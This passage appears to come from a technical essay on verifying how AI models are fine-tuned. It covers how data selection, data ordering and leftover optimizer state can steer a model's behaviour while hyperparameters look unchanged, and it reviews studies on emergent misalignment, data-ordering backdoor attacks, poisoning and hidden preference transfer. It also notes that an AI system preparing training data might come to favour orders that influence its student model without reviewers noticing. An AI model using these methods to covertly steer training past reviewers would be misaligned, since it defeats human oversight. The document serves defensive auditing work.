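$$w_1 = w_0 - \eta\,a_A\,(w_0 - 1), \qquad w_2 = w_1 - 5\eta\,a_B\,(w_1 + 1).$$

With both multipliers at 1,

$$\frac{\partial w_2}{\partial a_B} = -5\eta\,(w_1+1) = -0.55, \qquad \frac{\partial w_2}{\partial a_A} = (1-5\eta)\times 0.1 = 0.05 .$$

The second step multiplies the effect of the first by $1-5\eta$, which is 0.5 here, so the step on B halved the 0.1 by which A had moved the weight. We use the final loss on A as the score. Its slope at the final weight of −0.45 is −1.45. Multiplying each example's contribution to the final weight by this slope gives −0.07 for A and +0.80 for B, so A lowered the loss slightly and B raised it much more. Dropping B would actually lower the loss from 1.05 to about 0.41, a change of 0.65. The derivative estimate for B has the right sign but is too large because the loss is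 curved.

For a large network, a program applies the same chain rule backwards through every training step, so it has to store or recompute the intermediate training states, which takes a lot of memory or computation. The operator can then give more weight to the examples that improve the score, train again and repeat. This is useful to developers because it could help them find which data make a model better at its job. But the method works for any score the operator can differentiate, and the learning rate and the number of steps can stay as promised throughout.

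### Looking for harmful examples before training

An approximation that takes less compute ignores the later steps and compares only gradients. If the gradient for a training example points in the same direction as the gradient for an unwanted answer, training on the example should make that answer more likely. A reviewer could use this to screen a dataset, if the comparison works before the model has trained on that dataset.

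Reddy and colleagues tested the idea on the secure and insecure code. They collected clearly harmful answers from models that had already become misaligned, and scored each code example by how similar its gradient was to the gradients for those answers. They measured success by the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one, with 0.5 being the result of guessing.

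| Model that supplies the gradients | Before training on insecure code | After training | After training, with harmful answers from the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |

After the training had damaged the models, the method linked the insecure code to the harmful answers quite well in Mistral and weakly in Qwen. Before the training, it was close to useless. Reddy and colleagues also tried four smaller Qwen models that had not been through the training, and none exceeded 0.59. The score of 0.247 is worse than guessing, because the method scored the secure example higher in about three of four pairs. A reviewer checking the data before training would also lack the harmful answers, since the model that produces them would not exist yet.

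Screening did better on a less demanding problem. Reddy and colleagues took Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples, and removed the 20% most similar to a collection of unsafe answers. They measured similarity using the gradients of a small Qwen model that had not been trained for the purpose. They trained three models on the remaining data with the same hyperparameters and three seeds, then attacked them with harmful requests followed by a string of characters optimized to prevent refusals. For comparison, they had a language model read the data and remove the 20% that looked least safe.

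| Model | Attack success, all data | 20% removed by a language model | 20% removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

This is direct evidence that the choice of ordinary data affects safety even when the settings stay the same. Reading the examples hardly helped identify which ones to remove. The gradient method removed more examples with failed program runs and simple arithmetic stories, although Reddy and colleagues call these patterns "suggestive rather than established". It also removed about 40% of a subset that contains refusals of harmful requests, which few human reviewers would have thrown out. Removing more data did not keep lowering attack success, which rose back to 39% for Llama when 40% of the data was cut.

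Attacks still succeeded 30% to 41% of the time after the best filtering, so the method can improve a dataset but cannot certify one.

### What an approval of data has to establish

The insecure code, the teaching set and the 100 harmless-looking examples could each come with a hash and a signed statement of origin, so neither is enough to judge a dataset's effect. A reviewer also needs to see each request with its answer, because the teaching set differed from the insecure one only in its requests. The reviewer needs the pool that the operator selected from and the selection rule too, since leaving examples out can cause the damage. For records that outsiders could have written, the limit should be on their number rather than their share of the data. A limit of 0.1% of the data would have allowed far more than 250 documents in every model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch.

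Even with all this, nobody can yet reliably predict the effect from the data alone, so the approval has to include a trial. Someone trains one copy of the actual starting checkpoint on the proposed data with the promised settings, trains another the same way on a dataset already known to be harmless, and compares the two. One seed is too few, because three models went wrong with only one of two seeds. A smaller model is a poor substitute, because the models that consistently became misaligned from insecure code all had more than 200 billion weights. The test questions should include some that resemble the training data, because the effects of both the teaching set and the diluted insecure code appeared on such questions.

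Such an approval holds only for the checkpoint and settings in the trial. An operator that collects new responses every few hours would need a new trial each time. The trial that takes the least work is to run the update as planned and keep the updated model from users until the comparison is finished.

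## How much the order of the data changes

After a reviewer approves a dataset, the operator can still choose the training order, which affects the final weight even in the one-weight example. Training on A and then B took the weight from 0 to −0.45. If B comes first, its gradient of 5 moves the weight to −0.5, and A's gradient of −1.5 at that point then moves it to −0.35. Both runs use the same two examples, learning rate and number of steps.

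Each run ends with a lower loss on the example that came last. When B comes last, the loss is 1.05 on A and 0.76 on B, and when A comes last, it is 0.91 on A and 1.06 on B.

### The part of a run that depends on order

Let $g_j$ be the gradient of batch $j$ and $H_j$ its curvature, both at the starting weights $w_0$. Curvature is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it determines how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. Under plain SGD the first step moves the weights by $-\eta g_1$, so the second step uses a gradient of about $g_2 - \eta H_2 g_1$ instead of $g_2$. After both steps,

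$$w_2 \approx w_0 - \eta(g_1+g_2) + \eta^2 H_2\, g_1 .$$

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, give the general form for $N$ steps:

$$w_N = w_0 - \eta\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j + \eta^2\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j} H_j\, g_k + O(N^3\eta^3).$$

The first sum is the same for any order of the batches. The double sum multiplies the curvature of each batch by the gradients of the batches before it, so moving a batch earlier or later changes the result. The last term stands for further corrections, which are small only if $N\eta$ is small.

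In the one-weight example, A has gradient −1 and curvature 1 at the starting weight, and B has gradient 5 and curvature 5:

| Order | First-order term | Second-order term | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | −0.1 × (−1 + 5) = −0.4 | 0.01 × 5 × (−1) = −0.05 | −0.45 |
| B, then A | −0.1 × (5 − 1) = −0.4 | 0.01 × 1 × 5 = 0.05 | −0.35 |

The expansion is exact here because there are only two steps and the curvature of each example is constant.

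To see how large the effect could be in a longer run, suppose that no gradient has a norm above $L$ and no curvature exceeds $K$. The first-order term is then at most $N\eta L$ and the second-order term at most $\tfrac12N(N-1)\,\eta^2KL$. The ratio of these two limits is

$$\tfrac12 (N-1)\,\eta K .$$

With $K=1$, a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the ratio is about 5. The expansion is no longer accurate at a ratio this large, but the ratio does mean that nobody can rule out a large effect of order using only the learning rate and step budget. A low learning rate does little to limit the effect if the operator also takes many steps.

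### When order should matter little

A lower learning rate makes order matter less if the data are also well mixed. Suppose the operator replaces each step at a rate of 0.1 with ten steps at 0.01. It can train on one example ten times before switching to the other, or it can alternate:

| Schedule | Final weight, A first | Final weight, B first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step on each at 0.1 | −0.450 | −0.350 | 0.100 |
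| Ten steps on each at 0.01, in two blocks | −0.344 | −0.267 | 0.077 |
| Ten steps on each at 0.01, alternating | −0.312 | −0.304 | 0.008 |

The learning rates add up to 0.2 in each of the six runs, so a cap on their sum would allow all of them. Lowering the learning rate removes only about a quarter of the gap when the data come in blocks, but more than nine tenths when they alternate.

Larger batches similarly reduce the effect of order. If the program fills each batch at random from the same pool, larger batches have more similar average gradients, so swapping two of them changes little.

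A convex loss with a single lowest point also limits the effect of order, because any order that keeps returning to all the examples leads to that point if the learning rate falls to zero slowly enough. At a constant rate, this is only roughly true. The combined loss on A and B is lowest at −0.667. At a rate of 0.1, repeating A, B forever leads to passes that finish at −0.818, while repeating B, A leads to passes that finish at −0.636. At a rate of 0.01, the results are −0.681 and −0.664. Shumailov and colleagues found similar behaviour when they fitted a straight line to noisy points. With the data in an unfavourable order, the slope and intercept kept swinging around the best values, and a learning rate ten times higher made the swings much larger.

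A neural network's loss has many low points, so the order of the data can also affect which one a run ends near. Experiments are needed to measure how much this matters in practice.

### Image and news classifiers

Shumailov and colleagues treated data order as a security problem. They considered an intruder in the storage system or data-loading software who reorders the dataset without adding or changing any examples. An operator that controls its own training can do anything such an intruder can.

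They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on AGNews, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. They then repeated the training with several unfavourable orders. With 32 examples per batch, test accuracy was as follows:

| What changed | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Order of whole batches, with the first epoch's batches replayed | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
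| Order of whole batches, with new batches every epoch | 89.4–90.3% | 72.4–74.9% | 90.1–91.0% |
| Which examples share a batch, with the first epoch's data replayed | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |

Reordering whole batches lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 22 to 24 on CIFAR-100, and it hardly affected AGNews. But most of this loss probably came from replaying the first epoch's batches rather than from their order. Normally the program crops and rotates each photograph differently every time it appears, which makes it harder for the network to memorize the training set. Replaying the batches froze those variations. When Shumailov and colleagues drew new batches every epoch and still reordered them, the loss was at most about 3 points, whatever the batch size. The networks trained on replayed batches also scored above 99% on their training data, as they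 would if they had memorized it, and AGNews, which has no crops or rotations to freeze, showed no such loss. A run that replayed the frozen batches in random order would show how much of the loss came from order, but their comparison does not include one.

Rearranging the contents of the batches did much more damage. On the photographs, the networks reached their best accuracy in the first epoch, before the rearrangement began, and then fell to about chance. Drawing the data again every epoch did not prevent the drop on CIFAR-10. The expansion suggests that the contents matter more because randomly filled batches resemble each other, so their order has little effect, while batches filled in a biased way can have very different gradients. A promise that lists only the examples allows this kind of rearrangement, since the program still trains on every example once per epoch.

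In another set of experiments, Shumailov and colleagues planted backdoors using only unaltered photographs. In the most successful case, the trigger produced the intended answer for 91% of test images. Some examples repeated and others dropped out in those runs, so the results are evidence about the selection of data as well as its order.

Each accuracy figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs on the photographs typically differed by 1 to 3 points. Chance could therefore explain part of the reported effect of reordering a single epoch early in training, which left a network about 3 points worse 90 epochs later. The collapse after rearranging the batches was too large to be due to chance.

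### Accuracy for women and men

Order can also shift errors from one group of people to another without much effect on overall accuracy. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small network to predict from 2018 Californian census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. For women and men separately, they calculated the share of high earners the network identified correctly and the share of other people it wrongly labelled as high earners. They measured unfairness as the average of the gaps between women and men in these two rates.

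This average varied a lot between runs with the same settings. To find out why, they trained 50 networks with the same data order and different starting weights, and 50 with the same starting weights and different data orders. They followed the unfairness score from epoch 100 to epoch 300 and calculated how strongly it correlated between runs:

| Task and settings | Correlation, same data order | Correlation, same starting weights |
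|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Employment | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Smiling, from celebrity photographs | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Income, learning rate ten times higher | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Income, with 30% of the network switched off at random at each step | 0.80 | 0.13 |

Two networks that saw the data in the same order were about equally unfair at any given epoch, even though they started from different random weights. Sharing the starting weights had almost no such effect. Ganesh and colleagues trace the instability to small groups. High-earning women were the rarest group in the census data, and the networks' predictions for them changed almost twice as often as for any other group.

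The most recent batches had the most effect on a model's unfairness score. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 checkpoints from different runs and trained them all on the same sequence of batches. After one epoch (1,070 batches), the checkpoints' unfairness scores had moved close together, regardless of their earlier training.

They then took 50 trained networks and trained each for one more epoch on the same dataset in a deliberately chosen order. By choosing which examples came towards the end, they could raise or lower accuracy for particular groups, and overall accuracy hardly changed unless the order was extreme. One order made the networks about as fair as established methods for reducing bias did. Another made them less fair than ordinary training did, and it increased unfairness even in networks trained with two of those methods.

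An operator could therefore favour one group over another without changing the hyperparameters, the dataset or the overall accuracy. An acceptance test would catch this only if it reported results for each group. The network was far smaller than a commercial language model, with a single hidden layer of 64 units. But the finding rests on 50 runs per condition and holds across three tasks, so it is better supported than the results for whole-batch reordering.

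The scores also changed about as much between consecutive epochs of a single run as between separate runs. An operator that may stop at any point within its step budget can choose among several checkpoints without changing the order of the data.

### A network that learned from the order itself

The strongest claim about order comes from LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, who argues that a network can learn things from the sequence of its examples that no individual example contains. He trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 9,973. The training set had 300,000 pairs of numbers, about 0.3% of all possible pairs. He trained with four orders and kept the starting weights, data, optimizer and settings the same:

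| Order | Accuracy on new pairs | When |
|---|---|---|
| A new random shuffle every epoch | 0.30% | After 5,000 epochs |
| One random shuffle, repeated every epoch | 99.5% | By epoch 659 |
| Sorted so that the first number rises in strides of 99 | 99.5% | By epoch 487 |
| Sorted by the correct answer | 0.01%, the level of guessing | After 5,000 epochs |

The network trained with the usual reshuffling memorized its training pairs and learned almost nothing about addition.

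Networks can solve this task by representing numbers as combinations of waves. When the data came in strides of 99, the strongest wave had a frequency of 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99 and rounded. It was already the strongest by the third epoch, and LeDoux found the same frequency with all six seeds, although each seed gave different starting weights and a different set of training pairs. No single pair of numbers reveals the stride, so the order left a recognizable trace in the weights, and this part of the claim is well supported.

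The evidence that order decides whether a network learns is weaker. LeDoux ran the reshuffled baseline with only one seed. The repeated shuffle succeeded with all six seeds he tried, and the strides succeeded with five of six. Sorting the examples also changed which ones shared a batch of 256, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the batches' order from the effect of their contents. The results of Shumailov and colleagues suggest that this distinction matters a great deal.

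The task is also unusually favourable to fixed orders, because almost any fixed order of numbers on a cycle contains some periodic pattern, and the network needs periodic patterns to learn the task. LeDoux acknowledges that a fixed order might be useless on other tasks. When he used a smaller cycle of 97 numbers and trained on about a quarter of all pairs, networks trained on reshuffled data learned too, and the fixed orders reduced the number of epochs by only about 9% to 32%, depending on the weight decay. The order determined whether the networks learned only when the data were very sparse.

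LeDoux also calculates that about 85% of each epoch's gradient depends on the order of the data. The figure was between 83% and 89% for all four orders, including the two that failed to learn addition, so it is little help in predicting what a network will learn. He points out that it includes random differences between shuffles along with any useful signal.

At least on this task, repeating one random shuffle every epoch gave a very different model from drawing a new one each epoch. An operator who promised to "shuffle the data" could keep that promise by doing either.

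### Insecure code first, harmless conversations afterwards

LeDoux's transformer did arithmetic, and evidence about data order in language models is harder to find. The closest comes from Dubiński and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made them broadly misaligned, and then tried to repair them by training on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 harmless conversations. At a batch size of 4, one pass over 10,000 conversations took 2,500 steps.

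After the longest repair, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions and was about as truthful as the original model on a standard test. When a prompt asked it to format its answers as code, the misaligned rate rose about tenfold, to 0.41%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern with another harmless dataset and with DeepSeek-V3.1.

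The repaired model passes the standard test but still gives rare misaligned answers on a test that resembles its earlier training. The 0.41% rate is about ten of 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three seeds), and most of the misalignment came from two of the questions. A tester who knew which kind of prompt to use would need about 730 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

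In the runs described earlier that mixed the two kinds of data, the rate under the coding prompt with 20% insecure code was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. In the two-stage training, insecure code made up more than a third of all the examples, assuming the usual 6,000, yet the rate was about fifty times lower. Harmless data seem to have lowered the rate much more when they came at the end than when they were spread throughout. This fits the results of Ganesh and colleagues and the one-weight example, where the last data also had the most influence.

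Order may not be the whole explanation. Dubiński and colleagues were testing two ways to reduce misalignment, and they did not match the amount of data or the number of training steps between them. To isolate the effect of order, they would need to train one model on insecure code and then conversations, a second on the same examples in reverse order, and a third on the examples shuffled together. Researchers have used a reversed-order control in late pretraining, the last part of a language model's initial training on general text, but these experiments did not include one. The original insecure-code experiment is a very rough substitute for that control, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to behave well before researchers fine-tuned it on insecure code. The harmless data came first, and the model still became broadly misaligned.

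### Shuffling from a seed the operator did not choose

If an operator can influence a model through the order of its data, outsiders may want it to give up that choice. Random shuffling does this because any two batches are equally likely to come in either order. Averaged over all shuffles, and treating the batches themselves as fixed, the second-order term becomes

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_{j\ne k} H_j\, g_k ,$$

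which no longer depends on anyone's choice of order. In the one-weight example, the average of −0.45 and −0.35 is −0.4. But no single run ends at −0.4. A shuffle picks one of the two orders, so it prevents the operator from steering the result and leaves the chance variation between seeds.

An operator that picks the seed can still influence what the model learns. If some property of the model is normally distributed across seeds, the best of 100 attempts will on average lie about 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. Choi and colleagues derive the seed from the data, but the operator can still try many seeds because it chooses one of the numbers used to derive them. An adaptation commitment could prevent this by having the operator publish a hash of its dataset and settings before someone else supplies that number, for example by drawing it in public.

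Shumailov and colleagues say developers should be able to "show the provenance of randomness" behind their batches. LeDoux is more worried about AI systems that prepare training data for other models. If a developer rewards such a system for how well its student model performs, the system could come to favour data orders that strongly influence the student, without anyone intending it. A reviewer who checks the examples one by one would notice nothing wrong. He therefore recommends that an independent process randomize the order.

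The promise needs to specify how the data is shuffled. The program should shuffle individual examples across the whole dataset, because changing which examples went into each batch did far more damage than changing the order of the batches. It should also draw a new order every epoch, calculated from the committed seed and the epoch number, since repeating one order changed the outcome in LeDoux's experiments. The operator should also fix the stopping point in advance, because otherwise it could choose among the orders by choosing when to stop.

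An operator might reply that some orders are better than random ones, and there is evidence for this. The balanced order in the census experiments made the networks fairer. LeDoux cites GraB, a method that chooses the order to speed up training on standard image and text tasks. But LeDoux also cites a large set of experiments in which going from easy examples to hard ones helped only slightly on clean data. An operator with a good reason to use a particular order could publish its rule before training, so that a reviewer can include it in the trial. The operator would then lose some flexibility but keep most of the benefit.

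Shuffling does not protect against harmful data. The models trained on mixes of insecure code and harmless conversations, with no separate stages, misbehaved more under the coding prompt than the models trained in two stages. A committed shuffle guarantees that nobody chose the order to produce a particular result, but the result can still be bad.

It also covers only the data within one run. An operator that updates a model every few hours cannot shuffle today's responses with next week's, so the updates themselves still have an order. An operator that can hold back a collection of responses and use it later can decide what the model learns last. A promise for such a model should therefore require the operator to use collections in the order they arrive and to record any it discards.

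## What the optimizer carries over from earlier training

Data from an earlier update can affect a later one without appearing in its batches, even if an operator uses every collection of responses in order. A run that resumes from a complete training state starts with the optimizer's running averages of past gradients. A model's outputs depend only on its weights, so testing a checkpoint cannot show what those averages contain.

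### A leftover velocity

Take the one-weight example again, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum coefficient of 0.9. If the velocity starts at zero, the first step on A moves the weight by 0.1. If earlier training left a velocity of 0.2, the same step gives

$$v = 0.9\times0.2 - 0.1\times(-1) = 0.28,$$

and the weight moves by 0.28. A leftover velocity of −0.2 would move it by −0.08, away from A's lowest point, even though the batch contains only A. A second step, on B, leads to these results:

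| Leftover velocity | Weight after A | Weight after B | Final loss on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.28 | −0.108 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.360 | 0.92 |
| −0.2 | −0.08 | −0.612 | 1.30 |

The starting weight, data, order and hyperparameters are the same in all three runs.

The displacement cap for momentum assumed a starting velocity of zero, so it also fails when velocity is left over from earlier training. With gradients clipped to 1, a fresh run can move the weight by at most 0.1 on its first step and 0.19 on its second, or 0.29 in total. But a long earlier run can build up a velocity of almost 1, and two steps from there can move the weight by almost 2.

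### Direction and step size in Adam

Adam carries over two averages from earlier training. The first moment affects the direction each weight moves, and the second moment affects how large its steps are.

Suppose earlier data gave a weight a steady gradient of 1, so that $m=1$ and $s=1$, and the new data give it a steady gradient of −1. With fresh averages, the weight would move up by $\eta$ on the first step. With the old averages, $m$ becomes $0.9-0.1=0.8$ and the weight moves down by $0.8\eta$. It moves down for the first six steps and starts moving up on the seventh.

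Now suppose that positive and negative gradients cancelled out in the earlier data. Then $m$ is zero, but $s$ still reflects how large the gradients were. If the new gradient is again a steady −1, the weight moves as follows:

| Earlier gradients | $s$ at the start | Size of step 1 | Size of step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fresh averages) | 0 | $\eta$ | $\eta$ |
| About 0.1 | 0.01 | $0.95\eta$ | $5.1\eta$ |
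| About 10 | 100 | $0.01\eta$ | $0.09\eta$ |

By step 20, a weight whose earlier gradients were small moves nearly sixty times as fast as one whose earlier gradients were large, even though both have the same learning rate and receive the same new gradients.

With the usual decay rates, an old gradient's share of the first moment falls to 1% of its original size after 44 steps, but its share of the second moment takes about 4,600 steps to fall that far. An update of a few hundred steps therefore replaces nearly all of the old first moment, while its step sizes still depend mostly on gradients from earlier training.

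Old gradients move the weights before they fade from the averages. Xu proves that two different training states never become identical under the same further training with momentum or Adam. The proof reverses each step to recover the state before it. For example, after the first step in the table's top row, the weight and velocity are both 0.28. Subtracting the velocity from the weight gives the earlier weight, 0. The gradient of A there is −1, so the earlier velocity was $(0.28-0.1)/0.9 = 0.2$. Since each state has only one possible predecessor, two different states cannot lead to the same one. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and sets no minimum size for the difference between the states, so that difference may become too small to matter.

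### One stored difference, opposite effects

Xu also tested what the averages carry in language models, using the fact that a model can pick up a preference from another model's outputs even when those outputs never mention it. Xu trained copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, on lists of numbers in two runs. The numbers in the first run came from a model biased towards owls, and those in the second came from the same model without the bias. Xu then copied parts of the first run's training state into the second and trained all the hybrids on the same data, with no further numbers from the biased model.

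Copying only the first moment did not immediately change the weights, internal activations or outputs, but the weights and activations increasingly differed as training continued. Neither the first moment nor the weights alone reproduced the whole difference between the two original runs, but together they did, with a squared error below 1% of the error from predicting no difference. The second moment alone had almost no effect. When Xu replaced Adam with momentum, the velocity played the same role as the first moment.

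Xu then took the complete states of both runs, with nothing swapped, and put them through three kinds of further training. The measure was the log-probability of an answer that expresses the preference, minus that of a reference answer. The table shows how much higher this score was for the run that had started on the biased model's numbers:

| Further training | Qwen2.5-0.5B, 7 seeds | Llama-3.2-1B, 12 seeds |
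|---|---|---|
| Along one designed direction | −0.658 | −0.131 |
| At right angles to the other two | +0.008 | −0.017 |
| Along the opposing direction | +0.658 | +0.090 |

If the logarithms are natural, a change of 0.658 nearly doubles or halves the probability of the preferred answer relative to the reference. The three results came in the same order for every seed. Xu extended the further training from 8 updates to 16 for nine seeds on Llama, and the gaps between the results grew in all nine.

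The one-weight example shows how this can happen. Give two runs the same weight but velocities that differ by 0.2, and train both for five more steps. If every step is on A, the run with the higher velocity ends 0.46 above the other. If every step is on B, it ends 0.12 below, because B's steeper loss pulls the weight back so hard that it overshoots. To a first approximation, Xu writes the effect of a stored difference $D$ under further training $R$ as

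$$\text{effect} \;\approx\; p_R \cdot D ,$$

where $p_R$ gives the sensitivity of the final score to each number in the training state. $D$ is the same for all three kinds of further training, but $p_R$ depends on the data that come next. Nobody can therefore work out from the stored state alone whether it will strengthen or weaken a behaviour.

The opposite signs in the table are partly built in, because Xu designed the training directions using the direction that the score measures. The effects also come from differences in the complete state, including the weights, so they do not isolate the effect of the optimizer state. In a more natural test, Xu ran 42 continuations on randomly scheduled ordinary data. The formula correctly predicted the sign of all 42 effects, 29 positive and 13 negative. But Xu highlights only one seed in which an ordinary continuation was negative, so ordinary data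 may reverse the sign much less often than the designed directions did.

Xu's experiments use language models with between 135 million and 1.1 billion weights, and most use LoRA. The main measure is the likelihood of fixed answers, although a smaller test in which Qwen chose between two answers gave the same order. The results show that optimizer state can carry the influence of data no longer in the training set, but they are weak evidence of how much this would change a commercial model.

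### Step sizes that outlast a test

The second moment mattered much more in *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (Takahashi, 2026). Takahashi trained small networks to reconstruct two noisy signals from a code of only two numbers, which forced them to favour one signal. One group favoured it because its input was more precise, and the other because errors on it counted for more in the loss. After 500 updates, the two groups scored about the same on every chosen measure. Takahashi then gave both groups ten updates that favoured the other signal, and 67.5% of the networks in the first group switched to reconstructing that signal better, compared with none in the second.

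To find the cause, Takahashi swapped parts of the Adam state between the groups before the ten updates and left the weights alone. The table shows how much more the first group shifted than the second, on an index from −1 to 1:

| Adam state at the start | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|
| Each group's own | 0.197 |
| First moments swapped | 0.198 |
| Second moments swapped | −0.127 |
| Fresh averages | 0.010 |

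Swapping the second moments reversed which group adapted faster. This was partly due to a difference in average step size. When Takahashi equalized the average scaling in a repeat experiment, the difference between the groups fell from 0.191 to 0.088. The rest depended on which weights had the large steps. The network's first layer held only 5.9% of the total second moment, but swapping that layer alone nearly removed the difference. Swapping the output layers, which held 66.2%, had no effect. A summary such as the total or average of the second moment would therefore be a poor substitute for the full state.

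The early difference had disappeared after 500 updates in the new condition. Resetting Adam's averages did not always help, and with $\beta_2=0.9$ instead of 0.999, it made the two groups differ more. The networks were tiny, and Takahashi, the only author, reports that generative AI proposed and ran most of the experiments. But each main comparison used 40 seeds, and the large early difference recurred in three separate sets of seeds.

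An operator that tested both groups after the 500 updates would have had no reason to prefer either one, but the same ten further updates would then have produced different models depending on which group it chose.

### Old gradients and forgetting

Keeping the averages can also affect how much a model forgets. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, taught three small language models to label film reviews as positive or negative and then to sort news articles by topic, without resetting Adam in between. They split the loss on the old task into two parts:

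$$-\log p(\text{correct}) = -\log p(\text{correct} \mid \text{some old answer}) - \log p(\text{some old answer}) .$$

The first part measures whether the model can tell the old labels apart, and the second measures whether it still produces one of them. The first part improved in 16 of the 18 runs, but the second got worse in all 18. The models mostly still gave the right label more probability than the wrong one, but they had become less likely to produce either.

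Ruscio and colleagues split each Adam step in 13 runs into a part from the stored first moment and a part from the current gradient. In every run, the stored part pushed the model away from the old answers overall, while the current gradient pushed it back towards them. The harmful push came mainly from news-article gradients at least five steps old. The first moment left over from the film reviews contributed very little, so resetting Adam only when the task changed would have left most of the problem.

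They then cleared the first moment partway through training and rescaled the next step to its original size. These are the immediate changes in old-task loss for SmolLM2, the smallest of the models, at the eighth update:

| Optimizer and seed | First moment or velocity kept | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, seed 21 | +0.080 | −0.036 |
| Adam, seed 22 | −0.038 | −0.012 |
| Momentum, seed 23 | +0.100 | −0.275 |

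Keeping the optimizer's history hurt with seeds 21 and 23 but helped with seed 22. After 32 more updates, clearing it gave a lower old-task loss in all six Adam runs that Ruscio and colleagues tested. But clearing the history may also slow learning on the new task, which would by itself reduce forgetting. When they compared Pythia runs that had made equal progress on the new task, the average advantage of clearing shrank from 0.127 to 0.026 at one level of progress and disappeared at another.

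### Runs that hardly noticed a reset

In other experiments the optimizer state made little difference. In *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, Truong (2026) trained small transformers on modular addition and multiplication, which networks can solve with different combinations of waves, as in LeDoux's experiment. Truong treated each network's weights as a single vector, combined the direction of one network's vector with the length of another's, and continued training. In all 40 combinations, the final solution was closer to that of the network that supplied the direction.

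Truong repeated this with fresh Adam averages, with the first network's averages and with the second's. The similarity score, which runs from −1 to 1, changed by at most 0.08, and the solution followed the direction in at least nine of ten pairs under every condition. The weights mattered much more than the averages. But the averages had little time to act, because with Truong's $\beta_2$ of 0.98, an old squared gradient's contribution falls to 1% of its initial value after about 230 steps.

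The largest model in any of these comparisons is LLaMA3-8B, which has eight billion weights. *MISA* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that saves memory by training a few parts of a model at a time. The method discards Adam's averages whenever it switches to other parts. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on mathematics problems, restoring the averages later made no significant difference to the loss. In pretraining on general text, restoring them made the model's predictions worse, and Liu and colleagues say they have no particularly good explanation for this.

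This is good evidence that an operator can often reset Adam during fine-tuning without losing performance, but much weaker evidence that the reset leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Liu and colleagues compared only losses, and two models with the same loss can give different answers.

### The choice of optimizer

Even without leftover state, the update rule affects what a model learns. In the one-weight example, with A first, B second and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight ends at −0.45 with plain SGD, −0.36 with momentum and 0.04 with Adam. Unlike SGD, Adam lowers the loss on A and raises it on B, because its step depends little on the size of B's gradient.

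Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, measured this kind of difference in networks that forecast how much the share prices of large US companies will fluctuate. They trained each of four types of network with SGD, Adam and Muon, a newer optimizer. They then compared the 12 combinations in pairs, and in 59 of the 66 pairs they could not statistically distinguish the average errors.

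Cortesi and colleagues then gave the optimizers the same starting weights and batches. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimizer changed the forecasts 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as repeating a run with the same optimizer did. The optimizers' forecasts differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecasting error, but their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. When the researchers used the forecasts to choose shares, the amount of trading varied by up to 58%, but risk-adjusted returns before costs were similar.

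The learning rate and weight decay were tuned separately for each optimizer, so the comparison does not hold every hyperparameter fixed. Share prices are also unusually noisy. Simple linear formulas forecast about as well as the networks, which suggests that many different functions fit the data almost equally well. The optimizer might have less influence on which function a network learns in a task with clearer answers.

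In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025), Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues argue that researchers should choose optimizers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for speed. Unlike Adam, the optimizer Shampoo accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. Pascanu and colleagues expected this to avoid unnecessary changes to the weights and so reduce interference between tasks. In their tests, small networks learned to recognize handwritten digits two classes at a time, and networks trained with Adam forgot earlier classes much more sharply than those trained with Shampoo. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not fix this. They describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a proposed method, and the networks are too small to show which optimizer would forget least in a language model. Still, the result is a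 reason not to rely on a lower learning rate to make up for an unspecified optimizer.

### When a declared reset is enough

An adaptation commitment should always specify the optimizer, its exact formula and its decay rates. Whether it must also cover the optimizer state depends on how each update starts.

A declared reset is enough if every update starts from the published weights with all averages at zero. Outsiders then know the complete starting state without storing or inspecting it, and the displacement caps hold as derived. Old gradients still build up within the update, as in the forgetting experiments, but they come from data that the update's record covers.

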